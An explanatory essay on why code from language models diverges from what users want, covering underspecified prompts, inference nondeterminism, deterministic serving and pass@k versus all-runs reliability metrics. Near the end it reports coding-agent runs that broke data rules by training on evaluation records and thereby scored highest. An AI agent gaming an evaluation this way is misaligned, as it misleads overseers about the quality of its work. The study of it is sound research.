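# Why code written by language models departs from what was asked, and how the gap is measured and reduced

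## Intent, specification and program

People now obtain a large share of their software by describing it to a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. The description may be a sentence, a list of requirements or some pseudocode (an informal outline of a program's steps). Often the program the model returns does not do what the person wanted. The description may have left a point open, it may have been mistaken, or it may have been clear and the program departed from it anyway. These causes look the same to someone who sees only the wrong result, but they have different remedies, so research on the problem needs terms that distinguish them.

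A language model produces code one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If a program π consists of the tokens t₁ to t_k, the probability of getting it from a prompt d is a product:

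P(π | d) = p(t₁ | d) × p(t₂ | d, t₁) × … × p(t_k | d, t₁, …, t_{k−1})

For a fixed prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over programs, and each request draws one program from it. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) treats its code generator this way, as a black box that maps a task description to a distribution over programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimated how often a single draw from Codex, an OpenAI model of that time, would pass the tests for three small Python problems. The probability was 0.9 for adding one to every element of a list, 0.17 for summing the odd elements in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a string. These figures are out of date, but models still draw programs in the same way.

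### Intent and specification as sets of programs

Intent is what the person who asked for the program would accept, whether or not anybody wrote it down. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of programs, U. The set contains many programs because different programs can do the same job and people tolerate behaviour they never asked for. Someone who wants a copy of a code repository does not mind if the program also tries to install git on a machine that already has it. A program is correct if and only if it belongs to U. No procedure can test membership, since U exists only in the user's head, and the users the paper considers cannot read the program to check it themselves.

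A specification is the recorded statement of required behaviour, which can be a one-line prompt, a page of pseudocode or a formal document. It too defines a set, made up of all the programs that satisfy it, and a program conforms when it belongs to that set. Conformance differs from correctness because this set rarely coincides with U. Councilman and colleagues give the example of the request "create a file at /some/path", which leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions. The user knows some of these details and takes others for granted. Many programs satisfy the request, but only some of them are in U. Councilman and colleagues therefore expect the set for a good description to contain all of U and other programs as well.

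A specification is underspecified when programs with different behaviour all satisfy it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of each number, while another would expect 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A human programmer might ask which was meant, but according to Lahiri a typical model response keeps one copy of each. That is a sensible guess, but it is wrong for a user who wanted every repeated number removed.

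Deciding whether a program belongs to either set requires judging what it does. A test needs an input and a judgment of the output. The source of that judgment is called the test oracle, which may be an expected value, a reference program or a person. Comparing the program's text with a reference solution does not work because, as Chen and colleagues argued, the space of programs that behave identically to any such solution is large and complex. The specification can provide an oracle for conformance, but Lahiri points out that only the user can judge whether the specification itself is right.

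Much of this now happens inside a coding agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and executing tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the usual cycle: the agent breaks the task into parts, changes the code, writes and runs tests, repairs what fails, and repeats until every check visible to it succeeds. Because the loop stops when the checks succeed, a poor oracle does more damage here than it would if a programmer were going to read the code anyway. When the agent writes its own tests, the code and tests come from the same reading of the specification, so if that reading is wrong, the code passes the tests even though both depart from the specification.

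### Splitting a bill

Suppose a group of diners wants a program that splits a bill equally, and one of them writes this pseudocode:

```
share = round(total / n, 2)
return n copies of share
```

Here `total` is the bill, `n` is the number of diners, and the 2 sets the number of decimal places. The diners also want the shares to add up to the bill, but nobody wrote that down because it seemed obvious. The table shows the results for two bills under two common rules for rounding a number that lies exactly halfway, and then for a different program that hands out any leftover cent.

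| Bill | Halfway cases go to the even digit | Halfway cases go up | Leftover cent handed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.00 among 3 | 33.33 each, sum 99.99 | 33.33 each, sum 99.99 | 33.34, 33.33, 33.33, sum 100.00 |
| 0.25 between 2 | 0.12 each, sum 0.24 | 0.13 each, sum 0.26 | 0.13, 0.12, sum 0.25 |

For the bill of 100, a third is 33.333…, which becomes 33.33 under any rule that rounds to the nearest cent. The pseudocode is unambiguous for this input, so every program that conforms to it returns 33.33 three times, and the restaurant is a cent short. A faithful translation therefore violates the intent. Drawing more programs from the model would not help, because no program that satisfies the pseudocode would be acceptable to the diners. The specification for the file at /some/path was too loose but still allowed the right program, whereas this one rules it out.

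The pseudocode is also underspecified for the bill of 0.25. Half of it is 0.125, exactly between 0.12 and 0.13, and the pseudocode does not specify which way to round. Python's documentation, quoted by Storchaka (2018) on the language's bug tracker, specifies that when two multiples are equally close, `round` chooses the even one, which gives 0.12. In *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, a 2018 thread on a Python mailing list, Bronson reported that 2.5 rounds to 2 in Python and to 3 in JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, C++, Java, Go and Rust. Replies in the thread added that Julia behaves like Python, and that JavaScript and Ruby differ on negative numbers, where −2.5 becomes −2 in JavaScript and −3 in Ruby. A model that translates the same pseudocode into two languages, using each one's ordinary rounding function, can therefore produce two programs that give different results even though both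 conform to the pseudocode.

Adding "round halves up" to the pseudocode would remove the ambiguity, but the diners would then pay 0.26 for a bill of 0.25.

Financial software deals with this by replacing the rounding step. Betterment's *A Functional Approach to Penny-Precise Allocation* uses the largest remainder method, which rounds each share down to a whole cent, then gives the leftover cents one at a time to the shares that lost most in the rounding. *Allocation*, a page in the documentation of the currency library Money, describes the same procedure. For the bill of 100, three shares of 3,333 cents leave one cent over, and one diner pays it. This result serves the intent but departs from the pseudocode, because the shares are no longer "n copies" of one amount. A reviewer who compared the code with the pseudocode line by line would have to reject it.

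When shares are equal, the largest remainder method does not determine who pays the extra cent, because every diner loses the same fraction of a cent to rounding. Diners will hardly care, but a company that splits thousands of invoices between the same two accounts might care a good deal. Its specification would then need to say which account pays the extra cent each time.

### The gaps between intent and a working program

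*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for the whole chain. A developer or agent revises a program until an evaluator accepts it, which is written as E(P, R, M) = pass.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bill example |
|---|---|---|
| I | What the responsible people want | Fair shares that add up to the bill |
| R | The recorded requirements, that is, the specification | The two lines of pseudocode |
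| M | The assumed deployment environment | Bills in a currency with cents |
| W | The real world where the program runs | Whatever bills actually arrive |
| P | The program | The translation into Python, say |
| E | The evaluator that accepts or rejects P | A handful of tests |

M is the "environment model", and the authors warn that the word has nothing to do with language models.

The requirement gap is the difference between I and R. Krentsel and colleagues list four ways it can arise, and the bill illustrates two of them. One is omission, because nobody wrote down that the shares must add up. Another is ambiguity, because the pseudocode does not specify how to round 0.125. Their own example of ambiguity is "prioritize VIP traffic", which a networking team and the billing team may interpret differently. Requirements can also conflict, as when one strictly limits response time, another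 requires every request to be encrypted, and nobody has ranked them. Finally, people can change their minds, so a specification that was once adequate no longer is.

A program can also fail to meet its specification. If the translation of the pseudocode left out the rounding, the program would return 33.333… for the bill of 100, which violates R. Sion and April call this distance between specification and program the conformance gap.

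Whether anybody notices depends on E. Suppose the only test splits 100 among four people and expects 25.00 each. The program without rounding passes it. That is the evaluation gap: E accepts P although P violates R on some input that M allows. Sion and April turn it into a number by taking two test suites, one that the agent can see and one that it never sees, both derived from the same specification, and subtracting the pass probabilities:

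evaluation gap = Pr[P passes the visible tests] − Pr[P passes the hidden tests]

A positive value means that success on the visible tests overstates conformance. However, the measure cannot detect errors in the specification itself. If the pseudocode is the specification, hidden tests derived from it check for 33.33 three times, and the faithful but useless program passes every test in both suites.

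The model gap lies between M and W. Splitting a 1,000 yen restaurant bill in Tokyo among three people gives shares of 333.33 yen, which no one can pay because restaurants there bill in whole yen. The program that hands out leftover cents also fails, making one share 333.34 yen. Its logic is sound, but it wrongly assumes that yen can be divided into hundredths.

The notation is worth learning because one gap can be closed while others remain. For a fixed R and M, a sound formal proof closes the evaluation gap completely, because it covers every execution that M allows instead of the few that a test suite samples. Such a proof could show that the translation conforms to the pseudocode on every bill, but the restaurant would still be a cent short. Krentsel and colleagues call it false acceptance when E passes a program that would violate I under some condition in W. Their leading example is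 a key-value store (a simple database) that became faster because it no longer stored the data.

They also argue that in open and changing systems nobody can certify the requirement gap or the model gap as closed, and that teams should keep revising their requirements based on what happens after deployment. Their argument rests on the nature of intent, not on experiments. People find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the general rule behind it, and they often learn what they want by seeing a program do something else. The authors concede that both gaps can close in bounded cases. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, the requirement can be that the output equals (x + y) mod 256, and M can list every pair of inputs. Both gaps then close for that property, but not for others such as the circuit's timing or power consumption.

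### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from three collections of programming problems, or from altered versions of them.

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each has a function's name and arguments, a short description called a docstring, and a set of tests, with 7.7 tests per problem on average. The model writes the body of the function, and the answer counts as correct if it passes the tests.

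*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks, usually with a one-sentence description and three tests. Austin and colleagues found some of the descriptions ambiguous or short on detail, and prepared a smaller edition of 426 tasks that they had checked by hand.

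*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gathers problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and runs each answer against hidden tests, about 17 per problem in the original release. Each problem is labeled with its publication date, so testers can use only problems published after a model's training data ends.

In all three, the description is R and the tests are E, and the designers worked to make R match I. On 100 MBPP problems that exist in both editions, Austin and colleagues measured a success rate of 63% with the original wording and 79% with the edited wording. Their editing also repaired odd function signatures and mismatched tests, so ambiguity does not account for the whole difference. Jain and colleagues left out problems that accept more than one correct answer, which removes one kind of underspecification.

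Current models do very well on such material. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated, and it describes HumanEval as saturated too. In a pilot by Sion and April, a coding agent solved 19 of 20 tasks from versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests, leaving too few faults for the comparison they had planned. These scores measure conformance to short, carefully vetted specifications, so experiments on the requirement gap remove or garble parts of the descriptions and keep the original tests as a record of what those parts meant.

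## Why the same prompt produces different code

### Sampling

Most of the variation between two answers to the same prompt is deliberate. At each step a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula as follows, where yᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is:

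pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

A low temperature T magnifies the differences between logits, so the token with the highest logit gets more of the probability. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 2, the one with the higher logit has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2/T)).

| Temperature | Chance of the leading token at one such choice | Chance of the leading token at ten such choices in a row |
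|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 83% |
| 0.2 | over 99.99% | 99.95% |

Syntax determines many of the tokens in a program, but ten places where several tokens are plausible are enough for most answers at temperature 1 to include at least one token that wasn't the most likely. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that makes a repeated request use the same sequence of random draws.

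Some sampled tokens affect only a variable's name, while others determine the algorithm. Suppose a model answering Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list could begin the function body with either `seen` or `counts`. It would probably follow `seen = set()` with a loop that keeps one copy of each number, and `counts = Counter(items)` with code that drops every number that occurs more than once. Each new token depends on those before it, and the usual sampling procedure never deletes a token, so a single draw can determine which interpretation the whole program follows. Reasoning models can change their approach in the working they write before they answer, but that working also consists of sampled tokens.

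### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so it should return the same text every time. In 2024, Atil and colleagues gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, and none had the same accuracy in every run on all eight tasks. But when they ran Llama-3-8B, one of the smaller models, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was the same each time. This suggests the variation came from how providers serve models to many users at once.

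*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traced the cause to rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Adding 1230 and 4 first gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real formats keep more digits, but the sum still depends on the order, and a model's logits are computed through very long chains of such sums.

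The order of the additions depends on how the GPU divides the work. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of batch size with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When a request is alone in its batch, half the chip would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the row between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch contains four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole rows, so a single unit computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the user cannot see or control.

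A more common explanation had been that the GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines tested this by repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, and every result was identical to the last bit. Some operations do give results that depend on which unit finishes first, but a model generating text hardly ever uses them. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers.

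A difference in the last digits matters only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case from greedy decoding in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The outputs differed at that word, so every later token had a different context.

Such near-ties are rare for any single token, but an answer contains many tokens. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again on a server with changing batches, and compared the first 512 tokens of the answers. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. But once one token differed, most answers soon matched at almost no later positions.

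Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, and the equivalent split in a program might be between the variable names `seen` and `counts`.

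Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on code by running four small models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points across the twelve combinations when the calculations used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, it fell to 0.37 points. On a mathematics contest, the same model's standard deviation was 9.15 points with BF16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. The reasoning models varied more than the others. This fits the mechanism, because they write much longer answers and their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied.

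Other people's requests can affect an answer in ways besides changing the batch size. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. These have limited capacity, so the ones a token reaches can depend on the other requests in the batch, according to *DiFR* (2025). *Vosti* (2026) adds that servers also split long prompts into pieces, reuse stored results from earlier requests and compute several candidate tokens at once. Each of these techniques can change the order of the arithmetic, so making the GPU's calculations consistent is not enough if the rest of the server feeds them different input.

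### Deterministic serving and its cost

Thinking Machines proposed rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that they add the numbers for a given request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch size, and they cannot adapt to it. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers from Qwen-3-8B. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

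Both vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach, and later measurements show that it can cut throughput by more than half. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 845 tokens per second for ten requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed deterministic output, all eleven had to go through the slower kernels and the total dropped to about 415, a loss of 56%. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% on larger models.

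Their own system, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels and holds the batch size constant while the model writes its answers by filling empty places with dummy tokens. It processes each new prompt separately. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, it produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. This advantage depends on a busy server, because with a single active request most of the computation is on dummy tokens. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then recomputes the most recent tokens in blocks of fixed size. If it finds a difference, it goes back to the last matching token. More than half of the requests never needed to go back, and requests that do not need determinism skip the check.

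These guarantees hold only while the rest of the setup stays the same. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output when the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and the way the model is split across GPUs are all unchanged. The same prompt and model can therefore give a different answer after a provider moves to newer chips.

### How differences grow in coding agents

If a coding agent runs twice on the same prompt, only its first input is sure to be the same, because each later input includes tool output. This output can vary for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, Python's `os.listdir` returns file names in arbitrary order, and many test runners print how long the tests took. Deterministic serving would not prevent these differences, because the model receives different input.

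In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and change requests from GitHub with tests for the repaired code. They ran three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two agent programs and repeated every configuration ten times. Two runs on the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread of scores between runs in any configuration, and increased it in some. The study does not separate variation caused by the server from variation caused by the tools.

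*Skill Roulette* (2026) describes a test by Yagubyan of six models on 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call. Models that called the same tools in the same order from run to run also tended to complete the tasks correctly, but consistency in the arguments they passed to the tools had no significant relation to correctness. This agrees with the reasoning in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which expects the order of tools to vary less than the arguments because training gives a clearer signal about the right procedure than about the exact arguments. Two agents that search for slightly different words may still be doing the same job, but an agent that edits a file before reading it is probably not doing the same job as one that reads it first.

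Some of what users call nondeterminism comes from requests that leave part of the behaviour unspecified. Boreham (2026), in *The other kind of nondeterminism*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to handle a long series of bugs in the same way, by writing a fix, submitting it for review and merging it into the main version once he approved. In about half of the sessions, the agent also switched back to the main version and downloaded the latest copy, which he had not asked for. Both behaviours conform to his request. He suspects that slight differences in context caused the variation, which is plausible because each session concerned a different bug, but he ran no controlled test. Someone building an automatic pipeline on top of the agent could fix this by stating what should happen after the merge.

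### Would determinism solve the problem?

Many people who distrust generated code blame its randomness. They argue that testing one program is no guide to the next one the model might return, whereas a compiler can be trusted because it always translates the same source code in the same way. If a model also gave the same output every time, they reason, a prompt that worked once would always work, and people could rely on prompts as they rely on source code.

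Making a model's output repeatable does not make it reliable. Engineers can remove nearly all the variation from a single model call if they accept the trade-offs, and a prompt that produced a correct program would then keep producing it as long as the provider changed nothing. But a model with a fixed seed still makes all the usual mistakes, and it repeats them every time. *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a blog post, illustrates the difference with a thought experiment about a compiler that assigns registers (the processor's small storage slots) at random. The compiler would produce a different file each time, but people would find it just as useful because every file would do what the source code specifies.

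Let q be the probability that a program sampled for some prompt is correct. Deterministic decoding returns a single program, so it replaces q with 1 if that program is correct and 0 if it is not. This is an improvement if the program is correct, but the procedure does not ensure that it is.

Greedy decoding does not always return the program to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three programs start with A, and their probabilities given A are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Only one program starts with B. Greedy decoding picks A and then the most likely continuation, which gives a program with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, although the program that starts with B has probability 0.4.

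Lowering the temperature to 0 hurt one model's performance as an agent and made little difference to another's. With the simpler of the two agent programs that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise. Agents can also be consistent without succeeding. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve qualities of existing code other than its function, one agent based on GPT-4.1 had an overall improvement score of exactly 0.0 in all five runs.

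#### Nearly identical questions

In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson designed an experiment that separates random failures from repeatable ones. They wrote 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or short strings. One template asks for a function that adds up the even integers in a list from index p₁ to index p₂, inclusive. They filled each template's blanks in 100 ways to make a “neighbourhood” of questions that should be equally hard. They put each question to 22 models five times at the default temperature and five times at temperature 0, for a total of 1.32 million answers. They checked every answer with fixed tests and by comparing its output on random inputs with that of a reference solution.

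The table shows how the 60 neighbourhoods came out for two of the models.

| Result for the 100 questions in a neighbourhood | GPT-4o, default | GPT-4o, temperature 0 | Phi-3-medium, default | Phi-3-medium, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt correct | 13 | 26 | 0 | 10 |
| Some attempts wrong, but no question failed all five times | 26 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Some attempts correct, but at least one question failed all five times | 19 | 21 | 42 | 38 |
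| Every attempt wrong | 2 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

A perfectly deterministic model would leave the second row empty, because it would get each question either always right or always wrong. Temperature 0 moves both models in that direction. GPT-4o gained mostly neighbourhoods with no failures. Phi-3-medium gained ten of those, but it also failed every attempt in twelve neighbourhoods where it had previously succeeded at least occasionally. Honarvar and colleagues caution that these counts are illustrative and unsuitable for statistical comparison. Their statistical tests across all 22 models found no practically meaningful change in accuracy at temperature 0, but the share of questions answered correctly all five times clearly improved for seven models.

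Making a model deterministic cannot prevent the failures in the third row. One template asks for the number of submatrices of a matrix that contain exactly p integers. A model wrote five different programs for p = 107, all correct, and five different programs for p = 111, all wrong. One of the wrong programs counted only nonzero entries. The task is no harder with 111 than with 107. The models in the study date from 2024, so the rates are surely out of date. But a deterministic model could still fail in the same way, and repeating the request would never reveal it.

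#### Small changes of wording

Even if a model is deterministic and always returns the same program for the same prompt, it may return a different program when one word of the prompt changes. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) gives an example in which two descriptions of the same scheduling problem led a model to reason differently and write differently structured code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) replaces a single letter, as a typing error might, in prompts of roughly 100 to 145 tokens, and finds that this can lead to insecure code. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 models on 14,760 variants of HumanEval prompts that change the emotional tone or the writer's apparent personality but keep the meaning.

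Changing a prompt's wording can also improve the code by accident. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 52 cases on LiveCodeBench in which altered wording turned a wrong program from Qwen-7B into a correct one. In five of them, a different description of the input format led the model to write new code for reading the input, which happened not to contain the old bug. In three others, the paper identifies no feature of the wording that could explain the improvement.

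This matters because people seldom send exactly the same prompt twice. They read the program, add a sentence and ask again. A diner who adds "show the currency symbol" to the bill-splitting pseudocode has written a new prompt, and even a deterministic model might produce code that handles the leftover cent differently. Preventing this would require output that is stable under harmless edits. That is a much stronger property than repeatability, and none of the serving methods provides it.

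### What repeatability is good for

Repeatable generation is useful when someone needs to run the model again, not when they only want to keep a program, which they can save. The clearest case is debugging, because a developer who can reproduce a failure can change one thing and see whether it goes away. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) points out that when the same bug report leads an agent to different files and different mistakes on each run, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in that task or in the agent as a whole. Gond and colleagues also list integration tests, audits and the search for faults in the serving software that appear only with certain batches. Someone who suspects that a provider is quietly running a different model could also repeat a request on known hardware and compare the answers token by token, a check that *DiFR* describes as simple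 once inference is deterministic.

Deterministic serving also helps evaluation, but only partly. Bjarnason and colleagues found a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, so a published improvement of two or three points from single runs may be due to chance. Deterministic serving would let another laboratory obtain exactly the same score for a single model call, but it would not show whether that score was lucky, because a different batch order or a reworded prompt might have produced another. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend 32-bit arithmetic to anyone who reports a single greedy run, but if there is enough computing power, they prefer many sampled runs, reported with the average and error bars.

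## Measuring whether code is right every time

Averaging over many runs estimates the run-level pass rate, the share of all attempts that pass the tests, but people often need a different measure. A developer who tests each program and retries after a failure needs to know whether the model can solve the task within a few attempts, while a company that runs a model once per request, with nobody checking, needs to know whether it succeeds every time. A model can do very well by the first standard and badly by the second.

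### Capability and reliability

Researchers measure capability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which Chen and colleagues used when they released HumanEval. The matching measure of reliability is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both from n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

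pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) possible sets of k attempts. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

If 8 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 3, there are 120 possible sets of three attempts. Only two attempts failed, so every set includes at least one success and pass@3 is 100%. Only successes appear in 56 of the sets, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 51%. Unlike the formula with combinations, cubing overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky sample raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

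The formulas work only if n counts attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives an example in which someone enters the number of test cases instead. One agent submits a single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests, and another submits a single program that passes 2 of 5. Both programs are wrong, but the misused formula gives the first agent a pass@5 of 97.6% and the second 100%.

A high pass@k helps only someone who can pick out the successful attempt. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the results on a million flights the agents never saw. Ten of the 312 runs in their main experiment broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on records meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so anyone who kept the best-scoring attempt would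 probably have kept a program that violated its specification.

### What the average leaves out

The run-level pass rate does not show how success is spread across tasks. The table gives three imaginary models with the same average.

| Chance of success on each task | Average | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0.2 on the other half | 60% | 84% | 50% |
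| 1 on 60% of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The 8% is 0.6⁵. In the second row, nearly all of the 50% comes from the tasks the model always solves, because 0.2⁵ is only 0.03%. However the same average is spread across tasks, the all-five figure stays between 8% and 60%.

Two current models show the same effect on *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests agents on front-end web development. Kimi K3 had an average success rate of 56.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 55.7%. But GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on every run for 40.0% of the problems, against 20.0% for Kimi K3. It also failed on every run for more of the problems, 22.9% against 14.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore the better choice for someone who can't check the result and retry, though someone who can might prefer Kimi K3. Each run was graded separately, so some of the inconsistency may come from the grader.

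### Early measurements on ChatGPT

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, made the first systematic study of how much code varies between identical requests. They took 829 problems from HumanEval and from two collections with longer descriptions, CodeContests and APPS, and sent each problem to GPT-3.5 five times at the default temperature of 1. They then ran the five programs for each problem on the same tests and compared the outputs with one another, whether or not they were correct.

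For 75.76% of CodeContests problems, 51.00% of APPS problems and 47.56% of HumanEval problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. At temperature 0, the shares fell to 43.64%, 27.40% and 18.29%.

This measure is strict, since one differing program out of five can prevent agreement on every test. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the programs two at a time, an average pair gave the same output on 67% of the tests for a HumanEval problem and 27% for a CodeContests problem. Both comparisons measure only agreement, so five programs with the same bug would get a perfect score. For 39.63% of the HumanEval problems, at least one of the five programs passed every test and at least one passed none, which is a more direct sign of trouble.

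Ouyang and colleagues did not rely on pass@k because they thought developers were unlikely to keep asking until one attempt worked. Coding agents have weakened that objection because they test and retry automatically, but it still holds when there is no good test for checking each attempt.

### Sixteen models, five runs each

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and measured correctness instead of agreement. In March and April 2026, Zhou, Choi and colleagues gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a brief one, for a total of 16,000 attempts. The temperature was 0.3 for all models except one OpenAI model that does not support that setting.

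They compared the run-level pass rate with the all-runs pass rate, the share of problems that a model solved on all five attempts. The table shows the results for four of the models with the detailed prompt. Its last column is the fifth power of the run-level rate, which is roughly what the all-runs rate would be if a model had the same chance of solving every problem.

| Model | Run-level pass rate | All-runs pass rate | If every problem were equally hard |
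|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75.0% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2% | 74.0% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36.0% | 5% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32.0% | 0.5% |

All four models are much more consistent than the last column would suggest. They nearly always solve some problems and hardly ever solve others, which makes sense given that the 16 models together passed 90.6% of attempts on easy problems and 34.0% on hard ones. Qwen-Turbo is the weakest of the four and also the most predictable.

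Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap in the study, at 17.8 percentage points. It passed 269 of its 500 attempts. Of those, 180 were for the 36 problems that it solved every time. The other 89, a third of the passing programs, were for problems that it also failed at least once. Whether a single run solved one of these problems would have depended on chance.

Zhou and colleagues concede that the direction of the gap is mathematically expected. The all-runs rate can never exceed the run-level rate, because a problem solved in all five runs adds equally to both, while one solved in one to four runs adds only to the run-level rate. They also concede that models in the middle of the range will tend to have the largest gaps, because outcomes vary most when the chance of success is near one half. They claim the size of the gap as their contribution, which is fair, because a run-level rate of 53.8%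 is compatible with an all-runs rate anywhere from almost zero to 53.8%, and only repeated runs can narrow that range. The 17.8-point gap is specific to five runs, since extending to ten could only lower the all-runs rate or leave it unchanged.

The claim that the two measures can rank models in opposite orders is weaker. It rests on GPT-4.1, which led GPT-4.1-mini by 59.6% to 58.4% on single attempts but trailed it by 47.5% to 50.0% when all five attempts had to be correct. A rate of 47.5% is impossible with 100 problems, so something is wrong with that entry. With the brief prompt, GPT-4.1 also led on the five-attempt measure.

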